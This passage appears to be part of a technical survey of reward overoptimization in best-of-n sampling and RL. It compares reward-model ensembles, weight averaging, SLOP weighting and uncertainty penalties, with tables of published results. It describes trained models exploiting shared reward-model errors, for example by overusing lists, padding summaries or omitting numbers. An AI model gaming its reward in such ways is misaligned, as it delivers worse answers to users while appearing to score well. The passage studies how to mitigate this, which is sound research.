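Averaging reduces errors that the models make independently. In the earlier example where true quality and error are normal with equal variance, the answer selected by one reward model at n = 1,000 had a true quality of 2.29. Averaging five models with independent errors of that size would raise this to 2.96, since it cuts the error variance to a fifth. Averaging can also move the reversal to a much larger n. In the earlier example of Yano and colleagues' model, the reversal came near n = 7, and the scores had standard deviations of 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for incorrect ones. If independent errors cause all of the extra spread, averaging five models reduces the 1.5 to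 1.12 and moves the reversal beyond n = $10^{15}$. If the five models share half of the extra variance, the reversal moves only to about n = 120.

The mean gives little protection against a single very large error, because every extra point from one model adds 1/k of a point to the mean, without limit. The lowest score does protect against such an error, because it doesn't overestimate an answer as long as at least one model doesn't, and that model can differ from answer to answer. However, a single model that scores a good answer too low can cause it to be rejected. With independent normal errors, the lowest of three scores is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of five is 1.16 below, so the rule becomes more cautious as the ensemble grows. With the uncertainty-weighted rule, the developer sets the amount of caution through λ.

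### The five-answer example

The following example has three reward models and five candidate answers. All of its numbers are invented.

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.00 | 1.9 | 2.00 | 0.6 |
| B | 3.4 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 2.40 | 0.8 | 1.75 | 0.3 |
| C | 2.9 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.90 | 2.8 | 2.90 | 0.2 |
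| D | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.30 | 2.2 | 2.30 | 0.9 |
| E | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.10 | 1.0 | 1.10 | 0.4 |

Suppose first that the reference model never wrote C. Model 1 alone selects B, and so does the mean, because the other two scores are high enough to offset model 2's 0.8. The lowest score and the uncertainty-weighted score both select D, the best answer, and any λ above 0.08 would have been enough for the uncertainty-weighted score to do so. A higher score for B from model 1 wouldn't change the result, because under the uncertainty-weighted rule, raising one model's score stops helping an answer once that score exceeds the answer's mean by 1/(2λ). With λ = 0.5 that distance is 1, and model 1's 3.4 is already that far above the mean.

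The same caution can reject a good answer. If model 2 had scored D at only 0.7, both cautious rules would have returned A, which has a true quality of 0.6.

Both rules also need scores on a common scale. Reward-model training depends only on the difference between two answers' scores for the same prompt, so a model would fit the data equally well if all its scores were 2 higher. If model 2's scores were shifted this way, its scores for B and D would be 2.8 and 4.2. B's lowest score would be 2.8 and D's would be 2.3, so both cautious rules would switch to B. Subtracting each model's average score for the prompt's candidates from its individual scores removes the shift. Ranking by the mean doesn't need this correction, since the shift raises every candidate's mean equally.

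With C back in the set, all three rules select it, although it is the worst of the five answers. The models' scores for C are exactly as close together as their scores for D, so nothing in the scores marks C as an error. This can happen when all the models have learned the same error from the same data. Used alone, Model 1 still selects B, which is slightly better than C, so the ensemble does worse here than one of its members.

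### The measurements of Coste and colleagues

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models. Their reference model was a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model from AlpacaFarm, a public toolkit for this kind of research, labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 instructions. In one version of the experiment, they trained the proxy reward models on these labels unchanged. In another, they first reversed 25% of the labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

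The proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and each ensemble contained five of them. Every member learned from all the data, since training on less data gave worse models. The largest n was 12,500, a KL divergence of 8.4 nats, on 1,000 prompts. The main best-of-n results are for the 44-million-parameter proxies:

| Rule | Turning point, correct labels | Turning point, 25% wrong labels | Win rate against a single reward model at n = 12,500, 25% wrong labels |
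|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | None up to n = 12,500 | Below n = 12,500 | 57.8% |
| Lowest score | None up to n = 12,500 | None up to n = 12,500 | 58.3% |
| Uncertainty-weighted, λ = 0.5 | None up to n = 12,500 | None up to n = 12,500 | 58.2% |

The final gold score exceeded the average for the five single reward models by up to about 30% with correct labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones (the paper's abstract gives 70%). The paper reports these gains for the three rules together and shows each rule's gold scores only as curves. A percentage gain in gold score also depends on the scale's zero point, so the win rates are easier to interpret.

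These gains compare the methods at n = 12,500, so a single reward model with a well-chosen n would have achieved part of the 75%. The 30% is probably a more genuine improvement. Coste and colleagues found overoptimization hard to observe in best-of-n without label noise, so there was less decline to prevent, but the ensembles still selected better answers.

The win rates suggest that most of the benefit came from having five models and little from pessimism. With noisy labels, performance declined under the mean but not under the other two rules, yet the three win rates differ by half a percentage point, less than their standard deviations of about 1 point. The decline under the mean must have been mild or confined to a minority of prompts. The pattern is the same with 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, but the win rates are higher, at 72.3% for the mean and 73.8% for the uncertainty-weighted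 rule. The advantage over a single model is therefore much larger than at 44 million parameters, possibly because larger models fit more of the wrong labels, each model in a slightly different way.

An ensemble also protects against an unlucky seed. Among the 44-million-parameter proxies, the one with the highest validation loss showed no overoptimization, while others with lower losses did. A developer who trains a single reward model therefore can't tell from its validation loss whether it will be overoptimized.

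Coste and colleagues also found that going from three ensemble members to four noticeably improved the final gold score, while adding a fifth usually made little further difference. Most reasonable values of λ worked about equally well. Ensembles helped at all three proxy sizes and with smaller training sets, so their benefit added to the benefits of larger models and more data.

The selected answers weren't always good in absolute terms. When the prompt asked for the airport closest to Seattle, best-of-12,500 with a single reward model returned a muddled sentence about a direct flight from San Francisco. All three ensemble rules returned short, clearer answers that named the right airport but gave invented distances of 17.6, 10.7 and 23.7 miles.

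In reinforcement learning, the same ensembles were less successful at preventing the decline, and the choice of rule mattered more. The two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it on their own. Adding a KL penalty discourages the trained model from moving away from the reference model, and a penalty weight of 0.01 prevented overoptimization with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which removed a significant part of the gain. With 7-million-parameter proxies and noisy labels, the mean won 50.8% of comparisons with a single reward model, compared with 59.0% for the uncertainty-weighted rule. In best-of-n, the figures were 57.7% and 61.3%.

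This difference is plausible, because reinforcement learning can make an answer common that the reference model would almost never write, and the reward models disagree most on such answers. With noisy labels, the variance across the ensemble grew about 2.5-fold during reinforcement learning when the reward was the ensemble's mean, but only by about 20% when it was the uncertainty-weighted score. Best-of-n can't move that far from the reference model, so it has less chance to exploit the disagreement.

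### Cheaper ensembles and weight averaging

Five separate reward models use five times as much memory as one and five times as much computation to score each answer. Yu and colleagues consider these requirements too high for practical use. Sharing parameters among the models avoids much of the added memory and computation. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares three ensemble designs. Let M be the number of parameters in the backbone (the whole language model below the final layer), L the number in the final layer, and A the number in an adapter.

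| Design | Parameters for k reward models | Passes through the backbone per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models | k(M + L) | k |
| Shared backbone, separate final layers | M + kL | 1 |
| Shared backbone, separate adapters and final layers | M + kL + kA | k |

A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, keeps a weight matrix of the backbone fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. Training adjusts only these two matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-8 adapter has about 66,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Each member can then adjust the backbone slightly, which isn't possible when members share a backbone and have only separate final layers.

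Zhang and colleagues drew 50, 100 and 200 answers per prompt from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and selected among them by the mean score of three reward models of the same size. They repeated each experiment ten times and used GPT-4 to compare the selected answers with answers from a GPT-3 model. Every ensemble had a higher win rate than a single reward model. Ensembles of separate models and of adapters did best, which suggests that sharing the entire backbone removes some useful disagreement between ensemble members. If the backbone represents a bad answer much like a good one, every final layer receives the same misleading input.

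The adapter design saves memory, but adapters alone performed poorly on a backbone that had never learned to predict rewards, so Zhang and colleagues first trained the whole backbone on part of the preference data. Each answer also still needs one pass per ensemble member. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) warn in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* that these repeated passes can become a serious bottleneck in reinforcement learning, and propose estimating uncertainty from a single reward model instead.

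In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues got better results with a fully shared backbone. They put three final layers on one backbone with 1.3 billion parameters and used the lowest score. Under a gold reward model with 6.7 billion parameters, this performed about as well as three separate reward models, and it needed one epoch of reward-model training, against three for the separate models. The experiment used reinforcement learning, so it doesn't contradict the weaker best-of-n result for shared backbones.

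Weight averaging combines several reward models into one, so only one has to be run. In *WARM*, Rame and colleagues (2024) trained several reward models from the same pretrained model and averaged their parameters. Averaging the weights of two unrelated neural networks usually produces a useless network. It works here because when models share their pretraining, the points on a straight line between their weights also tend to be good models.

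If the members' weights θ₁, …, θ_k are close together, the averaged model gives nearly the mean of their scores. Write $\bar\theta$ for the average and $\delta_i$ for member i's distance from it. Expanding the score around $\bar\theta$ gives

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_{\theta_i}(y) \;\approx\; r_{\bar\theta}(y) + \frac{1}{2k}\sum_i \delta_i^{\top} H(y)\,\delta_i ,$$

where H(y) is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. The first-order terms cancel because the distances sum to zero. The price of this saving is that the members' disagreement disappears, so a developer with only the averaged model can't apply the lowest-score or uncertainty-weighted rule. In the five-answer example without C, an averaged model that matched the mean exactly would select B.

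Rame and colleagues tested the method on summarization with both best-of-n and reinforcement learning and report better overall quality. Their main result, a 79.4% win rate against a single reward model, comes from reinforcement learning. *Merge and Guide* (2025) supports the approximation in a related setting, where models that predict an answer's eventual reward guide its generation step by step. Merging the weights of these models closely matched a weighted combination of their predictions and did better in one comparison.

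### Tests with later reward models

Averaging also helps with reward models larger than the ones Coste and colleagues used. *BaseReward* (2025) combined reward models of 7 and 8 billion parameters that score answers about images as well as text. The ensembles ranked answers substantially more accurately than the individual models did, and weighting the members by their validation accuracy or confidence was not clearly better than taking a plain mean. As in the rank example, ranking accuracy can't show where the turning point lies.

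A reinforcement-learning test is less favourable to ensembles. Fu and Xue (2025), in *UMM-RM*, trained four reward models with 1.1 billion parameters and combined them with the same three rules, using a gold reward model with 13 billion parameters. They compared the ensembles with their own single reward model, which they built by copying some layers into eight parallel "experts", training these together and merging them back into one set of layers. This model generally reached higher gold scores than all three ensemble rules and a weight-averaged model. However, the base reward models were weak. On one set of helpfulness comparisons, a single ordinary reward model ranked 44.6% of pairs correctly, which is below chance, and the ensembles reached about 55%.

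Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, tested the rules directly in best-of-n. They took five existing reward models from three model families and scored up to 32 answers per GSM8K problem, written by a reference model with only 360 million parameters. Testing all 31 possible combinations of the five let them separate the effect of ensemble size from the quality of particular members. On 120 test problems at n = 32, the results were as follows:

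| Selection rule | Problems solved out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model, chosen on other problems | 9 |
| Mean of five | 12 |
| Lowest of five | 13 |
| Mean minus an uncertainty penalty | 13 |
| A perfect selector | 44 |

Two other rules were more elaborate. One weights the models by their estimated errors and solved 13, and the other is meant to correct for hidden common causes and solved 11. None of the rules differed reliably from the mean. Using five reward models solved 2.8 percentage points more problems than using one, averaged over the choice of single model, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. It also reduced the overestimate of the selected answer's quality. But the reference model was right only 3% of the time, and even the best rules missed more than two thirds of the problems for which a correct answer was available.

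Later best-of-n tests have therefore supported the early finding that several reward models select better than one, though the gain in the most recent test was small. They have not reproduced the advantage of the cautious rules over the mean. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation performed about as well as the plain mean, and in Afrin and Shihab's test the difference was a single problem. Coste and colleagues saw the mean's performance decline when they reversed a quarter of the labels and drew up to 12,500 answers. Neither later test used those conditions, and n was no higher than 200 in the first and 32 in the second, so they don't show whether the cautious rules still delay the decline when the reward models are larger.

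## Errors that reward models share

An ensemble can only correct an error that some of its members don't make. In the five-answer example, every combination rule selected answer C, the worst of the five, because all three reward models gave it a high score. Agreement among the members of a typical ensemble is weaker evidence of quality than agreement among independent models, because the members learned from the same comparisons. If the annotators tended to prefer longer answers, every member learned to reward length. The members often also started from the same pretrained language model, so they may misjudge an unfamiliar kind of answer in the same way.

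The two kinds of error have different effects on the scores. Suppose model i's error on an answer is $e + u_i$, where e is common to all k models and the $u_i$ are independent of e and of each other. For models on a common scale, Afrin and Shihab show that

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the mean}) = \mathrm{Var}(e) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{k}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{variance across models}] = \frac{k-1}{k}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

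Averaging reward models' scores reduces only the part of the error that differs between models, and disagreement measures only that part. A penalty on disagreement therefore doesn't correct the shared error e, however large the penalty's weight.

Afrin and Shihab prove that no statistic computed from the scores alone can separate shared error from true quality. If an answer's true quality rises by some amount and every model's error on it falls by the same amount, the scores don't change. The scores 2.9, 2.8 and 3.0 are equally consistent with an excellent answer and a bad one that all three models overrate. Telling the two apart requires outside information, such as a person's judgment or a solution that can be checked.

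If a developer measures reward models' errors against a noisy stand-in for true quality, the noise enters every measured error equally and looks exactly like an error the models share. Using two stand-ins with independent errors would remove this effect, because their noise would not contribute to the covariance between errors measured against one and errors measured against the other. Such a pair may be hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two scorers from different model families and found that their rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Two scorers that both track quality and err independently should not be negatively correlated.

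### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, built an early ensemble of reward models from copies of one pretrained model, giving each copy a new final layer and a different resampling of the preference data. Their results were negative, and they suspected that the shared pretrained model was the cause. To test this, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five differed only in the random seed, which set the starting parameters and the sample of pretraining text. They fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models for every size and task.

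The three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts (TL;DR), replying as a helpful assistant (Helpfulness), and writing summaries that are factually consistent with their source (XSum/NLI). On held-out data resembling the training data, the 25 reward models performed about equally well. At 3 billion parameters, their accuracy on TL;DR averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them each chose the best of 16 summaries, they agreed only 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 40% if they did not. With 64 summaries, agreement fell to 43% and 26%.

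Eisenstein and colleagues also scored each selected answer with the other reward models. For the largest models on TL;DR, moving from n = 1 to n = 64 raised the selecting model's own score by 2.21 points. The average gain was 1.96 points (89% as large) when scored by models with the same pretraining seed, and 1.68 points (76%) when scored by models with different pretraining seeds. A developer who checks one reward model against another with the same pretraining will therefore miss part of the overestimate. Both percentages hardly change between n = 2 and n = 64, as would happen if the scores were jointly normal. Within this range, the overestimate grows, but the other models' scores do not decline. Even 76% may be too high, since all 25 models learned from the same preference data.

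The next experiment compared two ensembles of five reward models. Members of the first differed in pretraining seed, while members of the second shared a pretrained model and differed only in fine-tuning seed. The table gives best-of-n results for the mean rule. Win rate is the share of prompts on which a larger reward model, T5-XXL, scored the selected answer above one from the reference model.

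| Task and reward-model size | Single reward model | Different fine-tuning seeds | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, n = 64, 220M | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| TL;DR, n = 64, 770M | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| TL;DR, n = 64, 3B | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Helpfulness, n = 32, 220M | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Helpfulness, n = 32, 770M | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Helpfulness, n = 32, 3B | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

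Ensembles with different pretraining seeds did better in every row, by 1 to 4 points. Because T5-XXL had been trained on the same preference data, Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the comparison for the largest models using PaLM 2 as the evaluator, which had not been trained on those data. Different pretraining seeds again did better on TL;DR, but the two ensembles did not differ significantly on Helpfulness. Both ensembles did better than a single reward model on both tasks.

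Cautious rules for combining scores again added little over averaging. At 3 billion parameters, taking the lowest score of the five differently pretrained models gave 88.3% on TL;DR and 79.2% on Helpfulness, less than averaging the scores did on both. The cautious rules did slightly better than averaging only with smaller models on TL;DR.

To get this diversity, a developer has to pretrain five language models instead of the one that the usual ensemble needs. Few developers could justify the extra pretraining for a few points of win rate, which is one reason Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 pretrained models.

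### Patterns that every member rewarded

Best-of-n sampling with n = 64 produces a modest KL divergence of about 3.2 nats from the reference model. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the reference model and caused scores to fall outright. On Helpfulness with the smallest reward models, halving the weight of the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 cut the T5-XXL score from 1.50 to 0.04 for the ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds. The greater diversity of the ensemble with different pretraining seeds reduced the decline, but its score still fell from 1.75 to 1.22.

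Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at what the trained models were writing. They used the 770-million-parameter reward models and compared the ensemble with its individual members:

- On Helpfulness, the share of answers in list form rose to about 50% for the ensemble and for three of its members. In the preference data it was about 8%, among preferred and rejected answers alike.
- On TL;DR, summaries became twice as long and copied much longer stretches of the post. The annotators had preferred slightly longer summaries, and training amplified this enormously.
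- On XSum/NLI, summaries became short and left out numbers. A summary that asserts very little is rarely inconsistent with its source.

The paper's explanation is that ensembles estimate their uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers in the training data, but underestimate it far away. There, all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Answers that all members misjudge in this way are real cases of C.

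The experiment did not measure the same patterns in best-of-n, but limiting n gives little protection against a habit as common as writing lists. If a reference model writes lists 8% of the time, at least one list appears among 8 candidates for about half of all prompts, and among 32 candidates for 93%. Reward models that all overrate lists could then select one.

These findings qualify the more favourable results of Coste and colleagues, who saw no decline under the cautious rules up to n = 12,500. The labels in that experiment came from a gold reward model, with only random errors added, which favoured no particular kind of answer. Human preferences also contain systematic errors, which every member of an ensemble can learn.

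### The arithmetic of correlation

How much is another reward model worth if its errors resemble those of the others? Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, work this out for questions with two possible answers. For each scorer, take the log-odds it assigns to the correct answer, which are positive when the scorer is right. Their main assumption is that these log-odds are jointly Gaussian across questions. Let there be m equally good scorers whose log-odds have mean 1, variance s and pairwise correlation c. The best combination is then a plain sum, and the square of its mean divided by its standard deviation, which can be called its squared reliability, is

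$$\frac{m}{s\,\big(1+c(m-1)\big)} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{1}{cs} \quad\text{as } m\to\infty .$$

The combined accuracy is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the square root of this number. With s = 1:

| Correlation c | One scorer | Five scorers | Unlimited scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (84.1%) | 5 (98.7%) | no limit (100%) |
| 0.2 | 1 (84.1%) | 2.78 (95.2%) | 5 (98.7%) |
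| 0.5 | 1 (84.1%) | 1.67 (90.2%) | 2 (92.1%) |
| 0.9 | 1 (84.1%) | 1.09 (85.1%) | 1.11 (85.4%) |

If scorers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, no number of scorers can do better than two independent ones. The same limit applies to best-of-n. In the earlier normal example, five models with independent errors raised true quality at n = 1,000 from 2.29 to 2.96. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, five models reach only 2.56, and an unlimited number reach 2.65.

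The Gaussian assumption makes this a favourable case because it uses a single number to describe the dependence between scorers across all questions. Real reward models might err independently on ordinary answers but all overrate the same rare kind of answer. Their average correlation would then be low, but the shared error would determine what best-of-n returns at large n. The formula therefore shows when adding models stops being worthwhile, but it can't be used to locate the turning point.

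### Scorers from different developers

Using reward models from several developers is much cheaper than pretraining new ones, and it should remove some shared errors. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) finds systematic differences in values between reward models built on Llama and on Gemma, two families of open language models, and traces them to the pretrained models. The differences persisted when the paper's authors trained their own reward models and controlled the source and quantity of the data. An ensemble built entirely on one family would share that family's bias.

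Models with different origins can still make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two language models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one dataset, compared with 13% expected by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer, but also between more accurate models.

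Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for current language models judging which of two answers is better. They used the formula above with s = 1 to convert correlations into an equivalent number of independent judges. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

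More independence did not always make a panel more accurate. Combining six frontier judges with five small ones raised the equivalent number from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges alone. The equivalent number measures independence but does not measure how good each judge is. These judges also voted on pairs of answers, and the correlations among reward-model scores in best-of-n could differ.

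A test under optimization pressure supports the same conclusion. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used the average judgment of four models from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families as the reward. Accuracy on GSM8K rose at first, but under extended training it fell while the average reward kept rising. Best-of-n with four separate scorers would probably fare better, because this test used reinforcement learning and one of the four judges was the model being trained.

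### SLOP: fitting the weights to true scores

If scorers differ in quality and share some errors, equal weights are rarely the best choice. Wang and colleagues propose learning the weights from a small set of answers with known true quality. They call the method SLOP, for "sharpened logarithmic opinion pool". It can combine reward models with language models, whose log-probabilities serve as scores. For scorers $s_1, \dots, s_m$, where $s_1$ is the reference model's log-probability, the combined score is

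$$S(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\, s_i(y) \;-\; s_1(y).$$

The last term corrects for the candidates already being drawn from the reference model. The net weight on the reference model's log-probability is therefore $w_1 - 1$, which acts like a change of sampling temperature. The developer can return the candidate with the highest $S$ (hard selection) or draw one with probability proportional to $e^{S}$.

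The fitting procedure has four steps:

1. Draw n candidates for each of the calibration prompts and obtain the true quality of every candidate.
2. Score every candidate with all m scorers, and set all weights to 1.
3. Compute the probability of drawing each candidate under the current weights, and from these the average true quality of the selected answers.
4. Change the weights slightly in the direction that raises this average most, and repeat from step 3. The GSM8K experiments used 500 repetitions and a small penalty on large weights.

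In step 4, apart from the penalty, the slope with respect to $w_i$ is the covariance between scorer i's score and true quality among a prompt's candidates, computed under the current selection probabilities and averaged over prompts. A scorer gains weight when its higher scores go with better answers among the currently favoured candidates. If they go with worse answers, its weight falls and can become negative.

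A scorer that is better than chance can still have a negative optimal weight. Take two scorers whose log-odds have means 1 and 0.3, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Under the Gaussian assumption, the best weights are proportional to the inverse covariance matrix times the vector of means, which gives 0.85 and −0.2. The second scorer is usually right, but it is more useful as a measure of the error it shares with the first. Subtracting some of its score raises accuracy from 84.1% for the first scorer alone to 84.8%, while giving both equal weight lowers it to 77.3%.

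### The experiments with SLOP

Wang and colleagues first used ScienceQA, a set of science questions with two to five answer options, many with pictures. Their reference model was LLaVA-1.5-7B, and they used an artificial reward model so that they could set its accuracy at any level. They fitted the weights on 200 questions and tested on the other 4,041. Without the reward model, LLaVA was right 63.4% of the time when sampling and 66.1% when always giving its most likely answer. Following the reward model alone gave the reward model's accuracy, even when that was low.

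With only non-negative weights allowed, SLOP was more accurate than both models across most of the range of reward-model accuracy, and roughly as accurate as LLaVA alone when the reward model was poor. With negative weights allowed, SLOP's accuracy rose again once the reward model's fell below about 40%, roughly the level of guessing, because a scorer that favours wrong answers can help rule them out. The fitted weights worked well with an unreliable scorer, but its errors were artificial, so the experiment didn't test how well the method handles errors that trained reward models share.

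The second experiment used four small language models, rather than reward models, to score up to 200 candidate solutions to each GSM8K problem. The score was the solution's average log-probability per token, and each model served in turn as the reference model. The fit again used 200 problems, leaving 1,119 for testing. The accuracies below are averages over n from 20 to 200.

| Reference model | No selection | Equal weights | Best ordinary best-of-n | SLOP, hard selection |
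|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 55.5% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 56.0% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 71.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.3% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

"Best ordinary best-of-n" is the best result from selecting by one model's score or by the unweighted sum of all four. SLOP improved on this baseline by 1.4 to 3.4 points with the three weaker reference models and by nothing with Phi-3.5-mini. Ordinary best-of-n, which needs no fitting, already gave most of the improvement over no selection. For Gemma's candidates, the fitted weights were 33.9 for Phi-3.5-mini, 10.2 for Qwen3, 2.6 for Qwen2 and about zero for Gemma itself, so the combined score depended mainly on the strongest model. For Qwen2's candidates, Gemma's weight was −9.4. Wang and colleagues also report that SLOP improved more steadily with n than the baselines did, though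 only up to n = 200.

A simpler method computes the weights directly from the means and covariances of the scores. For three of the reference models, it came within a few points of the gradient method. For Gemma, it gave 43.4%, slightly worse than no selection. The covariance matrix for Gemma was close to singular because some combination of the scores barely varied, so small errors in estimating the matrix could change the weights drastically.

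### Labels, shift and errors in the calibration data

SLOP needs true scores, which best-of-n lacks. These are easy to obtain in mathematics, where 200 reference solutions are enough to check any number of candidates automatically. For open-ended answers, labelling 200 candidates for each of 200 prompts would take 40,000 judgments, although a developer could use fewer candidates. The developer could also use the same labels to choose n instead, and Wang and colleagues note that fixing $w_1 = 1$ and requiring a non-negative weight on a single reward model essentially reproduces HedgeTune.

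Fitted weights can also fail when the questions change. In the two-scorer example, suppose the correlation drops from 0.5 to 0 on the new questions and the developer keeps the weights 0.85 and −0.2. Accuracy falls to 81.7%, below the 84.1% of the first scorer alone, because the negative weight no longer has any shared error to cancel. An equal-weight average would reach 82.1%.

Tests of a related idea by Hossain and colleagues suggest that this concern is realistic. They trained a selector to choose among four ways of combining judges' votes. With 100 labelled pairs from each new setting, it improved precision by 0.12 points over a fixed rule, a gain not distinguishable from zero. When they moved a selector between datasets, it gained 0.71 points on one and lost 0.74 on another. Choosing a voting rule is cruder than fitting weights, so SLOP might transfer better, but Wang and colleagues tested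 it only on questions from the same benchmark as the calibration set.

Better weights also can't supply information that the scorers lack. In the five-answer example, each model's score for D lies the same fraction of the way from its score for A to its score for C. Every weighted sum therefore ranks D between A and C or ties all three, so no weights, even negative ones, make D the sole winner. Selecting D requires another scorer that doesn't overrate C.

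The calibration labels must also be free of the shared error. If they come from a larger reward model that also overrates C, the fit will favor the scorers that agree with that model. Human labels have the same weakness when the annotators' own bias caused the error. If people rate padded answers as better, new labels from the same people will still associate length with quality.

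## Penalizing uncertainty with a single reward model

When several reward models share an error, their scores agree, so comparing them doesn't reveal it. A single reward model's inner layers compute much more about an answer than the final score shows, and a developer can use their output to check whether the answer resembles ordinary ones. In the five-answer example, all three models scored answer C highly, but this check might have caught it if C was also unusual in other respects.

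Let r(y) be the proxy score of answer y and u(y) an estimate of how uncertain that score is. Best-of-n then returns the candidate with the highest value of

$$r(y) - \lambda\,u(y),$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. To see what this can achieve, write q(y) for true quality and suppose that the error |r(y) − q(y)| is at most λu(y) for every candidate. Let y* be the best candidate and ŷ the selected one. The shortfall q(y*) − q(ŷ) is then at most

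$$\lambda u(y^*) + \lambda u(\hat y)\ \text{ without the penalty},\qquad 2\lambda u(y^*)\ \text{ with it}.$$

Without the penalty, the limit depends on the selected answer's uncertainty, and a larger n gives more chances to select a very uncertain answer. With the penalty, the limit depends only on the best candidate's uncertainty. The penalty therefore protects well only when the best candidate is an ordinary answer. It also requires a good uncertainty estimate u(y), and the methods below differ mainly in how they obtain it.

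### How caution works

Yu and colleagues, whose measurements of falling accuracy appeared earlier, call their method caution. It has five steps:

1. Freeze the reward model and take the output T(y) of one of its inner layers as the target. The main experiments used the tenth layer.
2. Collect ordinary answers by having the reference model answer a set of questions. Up to 5,000 examples from the GSM8K training set were enough, and they needed no labels.
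3. Train a second network P to predict T(y) from the question and the answer.
4. Rescale the proxy scores and the prediction errors to mean 0 and variance 1, using a separate set of answers.
5. For every candidate, compute $u(y) = \lVert P(y) - T(y)\rVert^2$, and return the candidate with the highest r(y) − λu(y).

Training reduces the prediction error only on answers like those in the training set. If nearly all of these state their result in the same way, P never learns how the reward model's tenth layer responds to an answer that states it differently. A large error therefore suggests that an answer is atypical. Strictly, it is atypical of the reference model's answers to such questions, which Yu and colleagues use as a substitute for the reward model's training data. The error doesn't measure whether the score is wrong, and a reward model can also misjudge a typical answer.

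Caution reverses a technique from reinforcement learning called curiosity. An agent exploring a game receives a bonus for reaching states where a predictor makes large errors, because unfamiliar states may contain rewards it hasn't found yet. The agent learns what a state is worth by visiting it. In best-of-n sampling, nobody checks the selected answer before the user receives it, so caution penalizes large prediction errors instead. Caution is also simpler because it trains P only once, whereas a curious agent has to keep retraining its predictor as states become familiar.

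Each candidate needs one pass through P and one through the first layers of the reward model, in addition to the ordinary scoring. Yu and colleagues say this extra computation is of about the same order as the scoring.

### Results up to n = 512

Yu and colleagues tested caution in the same setting as before, with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OASST. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, so the other two benchmarks test whether it works on unfamiliar questions. The table gives percent accuracy at the best n and at n = 512.

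| Benchmark | n | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Reward model with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | best | 79.3 | 81.3 | 82.6 |
| GSM8K | 512 | 71.5 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | best | 11.5 | 13.6 | 12.3 |
| MATH-500 | 512 | 8.5 | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | best | 17.3 | 22.9 | 18.5 |
| BigBench-Hard | 512 | 1.7 | 22.1 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, accuracy fell almost 8 points from its peak without the penalty, but only 1.5 points with it. Yu and colleagues describe accuracy with the penalty as rising throughout, which doesn't quite match this small fall. They also report a 15.5% improvement, but that figure compares the penalized method at its best n with the reward model alone at n = 512. Against ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen n, the gain is 3.3 percentage points, which is more than limiting n could have achieved.

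The combination was less successful on the other benchmarks. Its peak accuracy was only about a point higher than the reward model's, which is within the margin of error. A developer would have done better to use the reward model alone and limit n to its best value than to use the combination at n = 512, by 1.4 points on MATH-500 and 6.3 on BigBench-Hard.

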